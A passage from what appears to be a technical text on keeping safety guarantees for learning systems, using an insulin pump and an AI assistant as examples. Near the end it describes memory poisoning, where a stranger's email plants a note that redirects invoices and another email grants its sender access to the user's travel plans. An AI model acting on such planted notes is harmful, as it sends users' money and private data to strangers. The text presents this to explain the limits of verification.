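For example, let g be the change in the minutes per day that a wearer spends below 70 mg/dL. Over 30 test days, the estimated change averages −6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30. Student's t-test, a standard way to calculate the bound, adds a margin of 1.70 × 30/√30, or about 9 minutes. The upper bound is then +3, so the candidate might be increasing the time below 70 mg/dL, and the algorithm returns "no solution found". If 100 test days gave the same average and standard deviation, the margin would shrink to 5 minutes, the upper bound would be −1, and the candidate would pass.

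The split matters because a search for good candidates also finds some that only look good by chance. If 27 candidates were all slightly harmful and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 75% of the time. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the chance of passing a harmful one at 5%.

The algorithm also has to estimate how a candidate would perform without trying it on the wearer. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to past days when the pump used settings the candidate would tend to use. This works only if the settings varied, so the wearer has to accept some poor settings while the pump gathers data. The guarantee doesn't cover that period.

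The 5% limits the probability that a run produces a harmful update, but the share of updates that are harmful can be higher. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 wearers get a slightly harmful candidate and 100 get a good one. If the test passes 45 of the harmful candidates (5%) and 40 of the good ones, more than half of the 85 updates are harmful. The constraint still holds, because "no solution found" counts as safe and only 45 of the 1,000 runs produced a harmful update.

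### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, using one virtual adult who ate three meals a day, at random times and of random size. The algorithm adjusted the two settings of a mealtime insulin calculator, the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor.

The researchers assumed that a physician had specified a range for each setting, and the calculator used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. Some pairs caused frequent low glucose. The algorithm chose among 27 narrower sets of ranges. With so few candidates, it didn't need to split the data. It tested all 27 on the same days and divided the 5% chance of error among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original ranges.

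In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned settings that increased low glucose, which the researchers weighted by severity. It began finding solutions with about a month of data and always found one with about 180 days. A similar algorithm without the constraint often made low glucose worse when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low glucose. The unconstrained algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data to be safe 95% of the time.

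By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure on one virtual patient put the failure rate for that patient below about 1.5% at any given amount of data, well within the 5% limit. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten virtual adults in the simulator, with 32 trials each, and again report failure rates well below 5%. But even 32 trials without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 9%, so these runs are weak evidence that any one patient's rate is within the limit.

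Time with high glucose often increased, because the constraint covered only low glucose. When the researchers forbade an increase in high glucose instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" every time. They checked this result and found it was correct, because each of the 27 candidates would have broken the new constraint or done worse on the main objective.

The algorithm is only "quasi-Seldonian" because the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without this assumption, using the lowest and highest possible values, but the margin can be much wider. In the example above, a day's change could be anywhere from −1,440 to +1,440 minutes, so after 100 days Hoeffding's margin would be about 350 minutes, compared with 5 for the t-test.

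The t-test is therefore the practical choice, but it can miss rare disasters. If a setting causes a seizure on one day in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 days of data will include no seizures, in which case the test can't account for the risk.

### Longer waits and language models

A later experiment suggests that a real patient might wait much longer for an update. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software library, applies the method to a different virtual patient and reserves half the data for the safety test. The algorithm found its first solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time. No solution broke the constraint in 100 trials at each of ten amounts of data. However, the tutorial sets the safety threshold by simulating 5,000 days under the old settings, and no real patient could supply nearly 14 years of records in advance.

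Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same approach to language models. They use people's comparisons of replies to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They then train a candidate model to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, and test it on prompts they had set aside. They report that this produced safe models with high probability in trials on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

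"Safe" here means that the average harm score over all prompts is below a limit. If 999 of an assistant's replies score −1, and one that forwards the user's medical file to a stranger scores +500, the average is about −0.5 and the assistant meets a limit of zero. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, because the scoring model learns only which of two replies to the same prompt is more harmful. Adding 10 to every score would preserve those comparisons but change which assistants pass.

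### One person in twenty

Suppose a maker proves, with high confidence, that its product harms at most 5% of users. That claim would be true whether every user had a 5% risk or one identifiable user in twenty was certain to be harmed. The second case is plausible because failures often have a specific cause, such as a user's failing kidneys or night shifts. A user who knows that such a cause applies to her can take no reassurance from the guarantee.

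The maker could prove a separate bound for each group of users, if it knows which groups matter. A bound of 1% takes 300 failure-free trials per group, or 6,000 for twenty groups. This becomes impractical when groups are defined by combinations of traits, since ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups.

Thomas and colleagues instead use one person's data to guarantee something about that person. This is much better for the wearer with failing kidneys than a guarantee about the population, because the 5% chance of error applies to each wearer separately and depends on random variation in her data rather than on how typical she is.

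Its weakness is that each person provides little data. After thirty days with no bad ones, the upper bound on a wearer's rate of bad days is still about 10%, and getting it below 1% takes nearly a year of such days. If an assistant's user deletes a folder only twice a year, we can learn almost nothing about deletions from that user's data. Other people's data can still help find a good candidate, as long as the safety test uses the wearer's own.

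Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, show how much results can vary under a single risk limit. Their insulin controller forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes and reduces or blocks a dose if the forecast looks risky, after adding a margin based on past forecast errors. The total risk budget is 2%. Yet over 14 simulated days, three virtual adults spent 9.11%, 7.60% and 1.68% of the time below 70 mg/dL. For the first, that is over two hours a day. (The text of the paper gives 3.8% for the third patient, while its table gives 1.68%.)

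The results are consistent with the 2% limit, which applies to the average and slope of the forecast, not to time below 70. Insulin can take more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so a 30-minute forecast ends before a dose has had most of its effect. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising. By the usual measures, it still did better than two of the three controllers that Liu and colleagues compared it with, and the third avoided low glucose only by leaving glucose far too high.

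### Differential privacy

The guarantees so far depend on data that represent the person. Differential privacy has no such requirement, because its only randomness is noise that the engineer adds. Let M be a learning procedure, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

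Here ε limits a ratio of probabilities and is not a failure rate.

Suppose a keyboard maker wants to know how many users typed a clinic's name this week. Each phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who typed the name as from someone who didn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If an observer put the chance that a particular user typed it at 10%, a "yes" from that user's phone should raise this only to 25%. The maker can still estimate the total. If 1,000 of 10,000 users typed the name, about 3,000 phones will report "yes" (750 truthfully and 2,250 falsely), and the maker can work back from 3,000 to 1,000.

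To train a neural network this way, engineers limit how far any one user's data can move the weights, then add noise to the combined update. Google uses this method for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from people's typing to suggest the next word. In 2023, Google's researchers reported training and deploying more than twenty Gboard language models with ρ, a related measure of privacy, between 0.2 and 2. Lower values again mean stronger protection. The guarantee covers everything a user's device contributes, which protects the user much better than covering each message separately.

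If we add a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the definition, we can convert ρ to ε with a standard formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With δ at one in ten billion, ε is about 4.5 for the strongest of these guarantees and 15.6 for the weakest, which correspond to ratios, e^ε, of about 90 and 6 million. The weakest guarantee therefore gives almost no protection in the worst case. Typical results reveal far less, because with the bell-shaped noise that Gboard uses, the ratio is usually nearer e^ρ, or about 7 when ρ is 2.

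This kind of guarantee suits a model that many people share, but not one trained for a single user. If the assistant had an adapter trained only on its user's mail, a strong guarantee for that user would require the adapter to be nearly the same whoever the user was, which would defeat the purpose of personalizing it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the assistant's stored notes, because they are inputs rather than training data. A privately trained model can still read a note about the user's illness and repeat it to a colleague.

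### When the person changes

Most other statistical guarantees can fail when people change their habits. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run a trained policy 1,000 times and record which runs break a safety rule. They use a neural network to compress each image of the system's state into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, they draw a cautious boundary and a generous one around the states that seem safe. It is unclear whether the states between the two boundaries are safe, so the researchers train the policy further from starting points that lead there.

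On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the initial bounds put the chance of an unsafe run at 21–48%, and further training lowered this to 10–15%. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the range fell from 11–41% to 9–18%. The paper calls δ "confidence", but its value of 0.001 makes sense only as the chance of error. The bounds therefore hold with 99.9% confidence, but the failure rates they give are still fairly high. If each CartPole run after further training were a night with the pump, the wearer would have roughly one unsafe night a week.

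The exact figures also call for some caution, because the paper calculates its bounds with a simplified formula. For a boundary with one adjustable number, that formula gives a failure rate of zero after any number of clean runs, while the theorem it comes from gives about 6.9/n, in line with the table above.

Prashant and Easwaran assume that the runs they sample are representative of those the policy will produce in use, an assumption they call trivial. It's reasonable for a simulator, but a person's routine can change. Suppose a wearer's past data put an upper bound of 1% on her rate of bad nights, and she then takes up running one evening in ten. The data include no nights after a run, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. If all the nights after a run were bad, her overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

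One response is to allow for gradual change. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past period, fits a curve to the results and forecasts its performance in the next period. The old policy may get better or worse too, so the method forecasts both. It switches to the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound on the old policy's.

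Even if the wearer's body changes slowly, small changes can add up over a long run of decisions. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance can change. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward lies between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of what happens next shift by a total of 0.001 from one day to the next, the bound allows performance to change by 9.9 a day. After three weeks, it no longer rules out any possible change in performance. The researchers therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve.

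This assumption could suit slow changes in insulin sensitivity, but it excludes sudden ones, such as those caused by an illness or a new job. The method also assumes that the system's own past actions don't cause the change. This can be false for an insulin pump, because repeated low glucose makes people less able to notice the next low. A wearer who used to wake up during a low and eat something may now sleep through it, partly because of doses the pump gave months earlier.

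## Keeping a guarantee while the system goes on learning

An adaptive pump's policy changes even if its wearer stays the same. A pump that learns weekly gets 52 new policies a year, and a proof about one doesn't automatically cover the next.

Engineers can deal with this in three ways:

- They can re-verify the system, which means proving the property again after every change.
- They can allow only those kinds of change that always preserve the property.
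- They can prove in advance that a whole region of versions is safe, and let the system learn freely inside it.

### Changing the toy pump's settings

The toy pump is simple enough to show all three. Let T be the glucose level above which it doses and c the cap on active insulin, and suppose the pump adapts by changing both. One unit lowers this wearer's glucose by at most 55 mg/dL. By the same argument as before, the pump's doses can't take glucose below T − 55c from a safe start, so the settings are safe if

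T − 55c ≥ 70

The pump's initial settings are T = 180 and c = 1.5, which give 97.5. After a month of high readings, the learning algorithm proposes T = 150 and c = 2 to make the pump start earlier and correct faster. These values give 40, so the pump rejects the change. The next proposal, T = 150 and c = 1.45, gives 70.25 and passes.

Re-verifying the pump takes one subtraction. Raising T or lowering c doesn't require even that, because either change can only raise the result. The inequality also describes the whole region of safe settings, so the pump can change its settings any number of times without a new proof, as long as it stays inside that region.

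With the accepted settings, the toy pump starts sooner but lowers glucose more slowly. It gives 0.3 units at a time, so a cap of 1.5 allows five active doses, while a cap of 1.45 allows only four. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the fastest possible fall slows from 60 to 48 mg/dL an hour.

Switching between two safe versions can also be dangerous. Suppose the pump restarts to install the new settings and loses its count of active insulin. Glucose is 181, and the old version has just given 1.5 units, none of which has acted yet. The new version starts its count at zero and gives four more doses. The wearer now has 2.7 units active, which can take glucose down to 32.5. The proof for each version assumes a correct count at the start, so the update has to carry the count over.

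### Plans that change one step at a time

Gordon studied this problem for agents whose plans are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states joined by arrows, each listing the actions that take the agent from one state to the next. In her main example, one rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the first rover hands something over, the lander must eventually receive a delivery.

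Gordon's agents start with a verified plan and adapt it one small mutation at a time. After each mutation, they re-verify the plan if necessary. If it fails verification, they try a different mutation or repair the plan.

An assistant's plan could look like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox (start) | read a newsletter | Inbox |
| Inbox | open an urgent message | Draft |
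| Draft | check the calendar | Send |
| Send | reply | Inbox |
| Cleanup | delete a file | Cleanup |

The plan allows every endless sequence of actions that follows the arrows from the start. An assistant following the plan never deletes a file, because no arrow leads from the other states to Cleanup. It also eventually replies whenever it opens an urgent message, which is a response property.

Gordon proved which kinds of mutation preserve these two forms of property:

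| Change to a single plan | "Never p" | "Whenever p, eventually q" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or an arrow | preserved | preserved |
| Move an action to another existing arrow from the same state, or to an arrow back to that state | preserved | may fail |
| Move an action to a new arrow that leads to a different state | may fail | may fail |
| Add an action or an arrow | may fail | may fail |

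Removing actions from a plan preserves every property that temporal logic can express, because the smaller plan allows only sequences that the larger plan allowed, and all of those had the property. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can drop "transmit" from its plan without a new check.

This result depends on counting only endless sequences. If the assistant's plan loses the "reply" action, any sequence that opens an urgent message reaches a dead end at Send. Such sequences no longer count as part of the plan, so the response property still holds formally, even though a real assistant could open the message and get stuck. A plan that allows no sequences at all satisfies every property, so Gordon notes that the learner must also check that it hasn't produced a useless plan.

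A change can break a "never" property only if it lets the agent reach a state it couldn't reach before. If learning moves "read a newsletter" to a new arrow from Inbox to Cleanup, the assistant can now reach Cleanup and delete files. Moving an action to an existing arrow can't cause this, because the agent could already reach the state that arrow leads to.

Response properties can fail even if no new state becomes reachable. If "check the calendar" becomes an arrow from Draft back to Draft, the assistant can open an urgent message and then check the calendar forever.

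When a property covers several agents with separate plans, only removals are still guaranteed to be safe. Adding an action to an existing arrow in one plan can create a new arrow in the combined plan. So if a user's mail agent and calendar agent each learn on their own, someone has to check them together.

### Re-checking only what changed

Gordon developed algorithms that check only part of the plan after a change that might break a property. The fastest ones apply when an existing arrow in a single plan gains a new action. For a "never" property, the agent only has to check that the new action isn't forbidden. For "whenever p, eventually q", it checks that the new action isn't another p. If the arrow's old actions all counted as q, the new one must count as q too.

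She tested the algorithms on three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 combined states. The times below are averages over 30 runs.

| Change and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow gains an action, "never" | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Arrow gains an action, response, special test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |
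| Arrow gains an action, response, general method | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2 times |
| Any single change to an arrow, response | 0.771 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |

The nearly half-billion-fold speed-up comes from one special test. The general method, which restarts the search from the states that changed, saved little time on the same problems. The comparison also favours the special test because the full check looked for every violation and found more than 12,000 per run on average, while the special test returns only a yes or no.

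The special test never passes a bad change, but it rejects many good ones. Half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. Gordon argues that false alarms matter less when a test takes microseconds, since the agent can try a long series of changes until one passes. But the changes that pass may not be the ones the agent needs. The test rejects every new trigger, so an assistant that relied on it could never learn to open a new kind of urgent message. Gordon suggests running a slower check when the quick one rejects a change.

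### Why neural networks are harder

These methods work because a small change to a plan has a limited effect. But in a neural network, a training step usually changes most of the weights, and a single weight can affect the output for every input.

Deleting weights from a network isn't safe either. Suppose an insulin pump calculates its dose by multiplying glucose by one positive weight, multiplying active insulin by another, and subtracting the second result from the first. Deleting the second weight raises the dose whenever insulin is active.

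Some restrictions on learning preserve a property. For example, keeping the signs of suitable parameters fixed in a glucose predictor preserves the direction of insulin's effect. A pump that always gives the lower of the doses chosen by a verified old policy and a new policy can't exceed the limit proven for the old one. But each of these restrictions protects only a particular property, while removing part of a plan protects all properties.

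Re-verifying a small dosing network is often practical. The old policy can keep running while the verifier works on the new one, so an overnight check only delays the update. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the old policy stays in place. For larger networks, checking every update may take too long, so proving a whole region of weights safe at once becomes more attractive.

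### A safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what it means for learning itself to be safe. Let θ be the current weights, and let M be an update mechanism, which is any procedure that turns new data D′ into a change in the weights. Let φ measure bad behaviour on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every data set D′,

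E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over the original task's inputs x and their correct answers y. "Every data set" includes data that somebody chose in order to cause harm. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything from the new data.

To build such a mechanism, the researchers look for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region of weights that contains θ and in which every choice of weights keeps the average of φ at or below δ. Any training method then becomes safe if the system *projects* each update onto the region, replacing any new weights that fall outside with the nearest ones inside.

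A larger region generally leaves more room to learn, but finding the largest one exactly takes too much computing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore mainly use boxes, which set a minimum and maximum for each weight. They bound the network's output with interval arithmetic, as in proofs about a range of inputs, but here the input is fixed and the weights vary. For example, if a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2.

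The algorithm gradually enlarges the box, and a penalty counters this growth when the worst-case score exceeds δ. The last step may still enlarge it too far, so a separate check then certifies the finished box.

Boxes make projection easy, because the system only moves each weight that is outside its range to the nearest end of that range. For the toy pump, the box with T of at least 160 and c of at most 1.6 is safe, since its worst corner gives 72. Projection changes the dangerous proposal of T = 150 and c = 2 to T = 160 and c = 1.6. But it also changes the safe proposal of T = 150 and c = 1.45 to T = 160 and c = 1.45, because the box leaves out part of the safe region.

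### What the sample supports

The definition averages over every example the original task could produce, but engineers only have a sample. They must therefore meet a stricter limit on the sample than the one they want to guarantee. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the tolerated chance of error. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. If every set of weights in the box gets at least 90% of the sample right, the engineers can claim about 86% for the task as a whole. With ten examples, the margin would be about 39 points.

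Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a region can look very large if it only has to satisfy one or two test examples. The examples also have to be independent and come from the original task. They should not be the ones the algorithm used to enlarge the region, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm tests its candidate on fresh data.

Like the earlier limit on average harm, this guarantee allows a few dangerous cases. The toy pump's inequality is stronger because it covers every state the pump can reach under the stated assumptions.

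### The cost of staying safe

If the original model is acceptable, a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe, so a certificate doesn't show that a system can still learn. Engineers have to measure that separately.

In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits, then two more, and had to tell all four apart. When it learned inside an ordinary box, it got only 20% of the new pair right, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The guarantee for the first pair had left it almost no useful room to learn.

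The researchers then froze some weights and enlarged the box only for the others. When they chose the weights using data from the first pair, accuracy on the new pair rose to about 39%. When they instead used a sample of the new data, they could identify the weights the new task needed, and freezing the other 82.5% raised accuracy to 73%, although the results varied a lot between runs. Doing this for a pump would require some idea, before the region is fixed, of what the pump will need to learn.

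The size of a box was also a poor predictor of its usefulness. The boxes that led to the best results on the new digits appeared early in the computation, and later growth seemed to be mainly in weights that hardly affected the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes and choose among them when the new data arrive.

The extra computing time was moderate. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. Finding the safe region took about 13 of the 43 seconds.

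If a model must also keep its performance on each new task, its weights have to stay where the regions for all the tasks overlap, and this overlap shrinks as tasks accumulate. Storing some old examples helps, because the algorithm can use them to compute a new region around the current weights.

Large networks are harder, because interval bounds get looser with each layer. In a deep network, the early layers may end up almost frozen. In the tests with language models, five existing models turned text into lists of numbers, and a single linear layer used those numbers to detect hate speech. Only that layer learned, and the certificate covered only that layer. The guarantees were useful for this task, but they are much narrower than a guarantee about an assistant that writes replies and calls tools.

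The claim that doing nothing is safe also depends on the original task staying the same. If the wearer's sensitivity to insulin rose to 75 mg/dL per unit, the toy pump's original settings would allow glucose to fall to 67.5 mg/dL. A pump that had stopped learning would then be unsafe even though its settings hadn't changed.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

Verifiers can save time by reusing results from earlier queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for verifiers that split a problem according to which neurons are active. When the verifier shows that a combination of active and inactive neurons can't lead to a violation, it stores that combination as a *conflict*. In later queries, a solver for true-or-false problems uses the stored conflicts to skip cases the verifier has already ruled out.

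This made verification up to 1.9 times faster in tests on three kinds of task that require many related queries. One was finding the largest neighbourhood around an input in which the network's answer stays the same.

A conflict remains valid if the new query concerns the same network and all its inputs and unsafe outputs were included in the old query. For example, a pump maker who has checked glucose readings from 70 to 120 could reuse the conflicts when checking readings from 70 to 90.

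Conflicts don't carry over to new weights. In the small network used earlier, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two neurons can never both be active, so a verifier can store that combination as a conflict. Suppose a training step changes the network to

ReLU(x + 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − x)

Now both neurons are active for every x between −0.1 and 0.1. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip those inputs and could approve an unsafe network.

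Elsaleh and colleagues also mention earlier work that starts a new search from the places where the last one ended. This approach is better suited to retraining. A verifier could reuse the old splits of the problem and calculate new bounds for every part. If the weights had changed only a little, the old splits would probably still work well, and a bad split would slow the proof without making it unsound.

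### Proving how a model changed

Sometimes the person who has to approve an update can't see the weights. A company may want to keep them secret, and an adapter trained on someone's mail may reveal private information. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose a method for proving that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base model only in an approved way.

The publisher of the base model and the person who fine-tunes it each publish a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the weights is true but reveals nothing else about them. The scheme covers three classes of change:

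- *Small changes*, where the square root of the sum of all squared changes is below a limit.
- *Low-rank changes*, where the changes to a table of weights are a sum of a few simple patterns, each produced by multiplying one column by one row. LoRA, a common way to train adapters, produces changes of this kind.
- *Sparse changes*, where only a limited number of weights differ.

The check for sparse changes lets a short proof cover millions of weights. The fine-tuner commits to a list of the weights that changed and by how much. The check then multiplies the change in each weight by a random number, adds up the results, and compares the total for the real change with the total for the list. If the list omits even one altered weight, the two totals are extremely unlikely to match.

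Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. The proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. The checker accepted all 48 low-rank changes when the limit was rank 8, the rank used in fine-tuning, and rejected all 48 when the limit was rank 4. The prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so its timings are only a rough guide.

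The evidence for the limit on size is weaker. To test this limit, the checker adds up the changes 40 times, each time with random plus and minus signs, and accepts the update if every sum is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that this caught 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size. But their formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted size, which the sums for such updates would rarely reach, so the check should catch only about 13% of them. Their proof sketch also uses an upper bound on the chance of a large sum where it needs a lower bound. These problems also affect the GPT-2 result, because 24 tables relied on the size check.

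### A small change can have a large effect

Even a correct proof of how much a system will change doesn't prove how it will behave. With T = 150 and c = 1.45, the toy pump is just inside the safe region. Raising the cap c by only 0.01 gives 69.7, which is unsafe, but raising the threshold T by 30 is safe.

An assistant can be just as sensitive. If it scores "archive" at 2.00 and "delete" at 1.99 and picks the higher-scoring action, a tiny change in one weight can make it delete the message. Limiting the rank of the weight change gives even less protection, because a low-rank change can be any size. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend combining it with tests of behaviour.

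A limit on the size of a weight change can imply something about behaviour if we know how strongly the behaviour depends on the weights. At the toy pump's original settings, T − 55c is 27.5 above the minimum, so any change of size up to 0.49 is safe, whatever its direction. But a limit of 0.49 would also rule out the safe move to T = 150 and c = 1.45, which has a size of about 30. For a large network, the corresponding limit could be strict enough to prevent any useful learning.

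A publisher could combine a size limit with a safe region. Suppose the publisher has certified a box in which every weight can move by at least r in either direction. Any update of total size r or less stays inside the box. A checker with a sound proof of the update's size could then confirm, without seeing the new weights, that the guarantee still applies.

### When the weights stay the same

An assistant that adapts through memory could behave very differently from one month to the next and still pass all of these checks, because its weights never change. A fine-tuning proof would correctly show a difference of zero, and the weights would stay in their safe region.

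Suppose a stranger's email says that all invoices should now go to a new address, and the assistant saves this as a note. The next time the user asks it to send an invoice, it may use the stranger's address.

A certificate for average behaviour wouldn't rule this out, because it covers only the kinds of input in the engineers' sample, and none of those inputs contained the stranger's note.

Re-verifying the assistant after every new note isn't realistic, because the proof would still have to cover every email that might arrive next. The maker could rerun a set of tests each time, which might catch an obvious problem but would not be a proof.

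Restricting the assistant to safe kinds of memory change is also difficult. Deleting part of one of Gordon's plans is always safe, but deleting a note may not be. If the assistant deletes the note "Never forward bills from my clinic", it may start forwarding them.

Checking each note separately isn't enough, because notes can interact. "Send my travel plans to family without asking" is a reasonable preference, and "Ana is family" looks like a harmless fact. Together, they let the assistant send Ana the user's travel plans without asking. If the assistant learned the second note from an email Ana wrote, she has in effect given herself permission to receive those plans.

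Proving a whole region safe in advance can work if the memory is small and structured. Suppose the earlier assistant, which accepts only 1,000 possible requests to move meetings, can remember one of four meeting lengths, one of three tones and one of five starting hours. There are 60 possible memories, so engineers can check all 60,000 combinations of memory and request, under the same conditions as before. The assistant can then keep adapting within those 60 memories without a new proof.

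This approach soon becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no preferences would give over a billion possible memories and more than a trillion combinations to check. Free-text notes allow vastly more. A designer who wants to keep free-text notes needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on what they contain, such as one about the code that carries out the assistant's tool calls.

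## Proving the program around the learned part

A proof about a pump's shield, or about the gateway that carries out an assistant's tool calls, treats the policy's outputs as suggestions and allows for any possible output. The proof therefore remains valid however learning changes the policy, but it doesn't verify the policy itself.

The proof needs a set W of safe states. For every state in W and every suggestion, the action that the surrounding code carries out must lead to a state in W. The hard part is finding W, because each of its states must have at least one acceptable action.

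### Building a shield

An algorithm can find W from a specification and an environment model, then use W to build a shield. *Neural Simplex Architecture* credits Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with building shields this way from temporal-logic specifications.

Take a very coarse pump that decides once an hour whether to give one unit of insulin. A unit does nothing for two hours and lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL during the third. In any hour the wearer may also eat something that raises glucose by 40. Glucose takes the values 40, 80, 120 and so on up to 400, and only 40 is unsafe. A state consists of the glucose level and whether the pump gave a unit one hour ago and two hours ago, which makes 40 states. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe ones:

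1. It marks the four states with glucose at 40.
2. It marks every state from which the wearer could reach a marked state whatever the pump does next. These are the two states with glucose at 80 and a unit due to act in the coming hour.
3. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new. The next round marks glucose at 80 with a unit due an hour later, and glucose at 120 with units due in both hours. The round after that marks nothing.
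4. In the 32 remaining states, which form W, the shield allows a dose only if every state that could follow is also in W.

At a glucose of 120, the finished shield allows a unit of insulin if none is pending and blocks it if one unit is already pending. The toy pump needed the same kind of invariant earlier, but here the algorithm found it automatically.

The result depends on the environment model. If the engineer had assumed that the wearer eats every hour, the algorithm would have marked only the four states at 40, and the shield would have allowed every dose at 80 or above. The shield would still be correct for that model, but it would be dangerous for a wearer who skips a meal.

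The number of states is also a problem. With five-minute cycles, two hours contain 24 decisions, so even if each decision is only whether to give a dose, there are nearly 17 million possible dosing histories for each glucose level. The method needs a finite number of states and actions, so engineers have to simplify a realistic model of the body before they can use the method.

### A simple controller in reserve

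The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids listing the states by relying on a second controller that engineers already trust. An unproved *advanced controller* normally runs the system. Engineers prove that a simple *baseline controller* keeps the system safe if it takes over anywhere in a set of states called the *recoverable region*. A *decision module* checks each action of the advanced controller and switches to the baseline if the action would take the system out of that region.

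*Neural Simplex Architecture* illustrates this with a small rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second. Its baseline controller can brake the rover from full speed to a stop within 0.2 metres. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a centimetre for the sensors' blind spots gives 0.41 metres, so when the rover is at full speed, the baseline must take over before the nearest obstacle is closer than that.

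In the original design, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until somebody turned it on again. In a pump, one bad suggestion at night would then leave the wearer with the crude controller until morning. The newer architecture hands control back, but the condition for this is stricter than the one for taking it away. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few moments. The rover's network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For the artificial pancreas, the decision module simulates the network for a short period and hands back control if no new switch would occur.

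While the baseline is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that the system does not execute. A simulator computes what each action would have done, and the network trains on the results, with a large penalty for leaving the recoverable region.

In the artificial pancreas study, the baseline controller only turns the insulin off. The researchers stopped the network's initial training early, to imitate a controller that no longer fits its patient, and then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting states. The system switched to the baseline in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. The researchers also tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 further starting states. It left the recoverable region in every run before retraining and in none afterwards. Its average reward, which measured how close glucose stayed to the target, was 2.9 times as high after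 retraining as before.

The improvement looks large partly because the starting point was so bad. The paper also reports 61 retraining updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that should each have produced at least one. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, so the decision module is still needed.

The guarantee doesn't depend on any of this, but it covers only low glucose. A state counts as recoverable if glucose would stay above the floor with the pump off, and switching the pump off doesn't help a wearer whose glucose is too high. The check also assumes that the decision module has access to the full state of the body, including insulin that no sensor measures, and that the model describes the wearer accurately.

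In another experiment in the paper, the researchers trained networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, a shield replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable action. They then tested the networks without a shield. Those that had learned from replacements made an unrecoverable choice in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps, while the penalised ones never did in runs of 500 steps. A pump, or any other system that learns behind a shield, may therefore behave well with the shield but have a policy that would be dangerous without it.

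Later insulin research has moved away from this design in two ways. The 2025 controller by Liu and colleagues also blocks doses from a learned policy, but it relies on a statistical forecast instead of a proved recoverable region. In 2026, Singh and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a fixed formula and proved the formula safe.

### A household robot's rules

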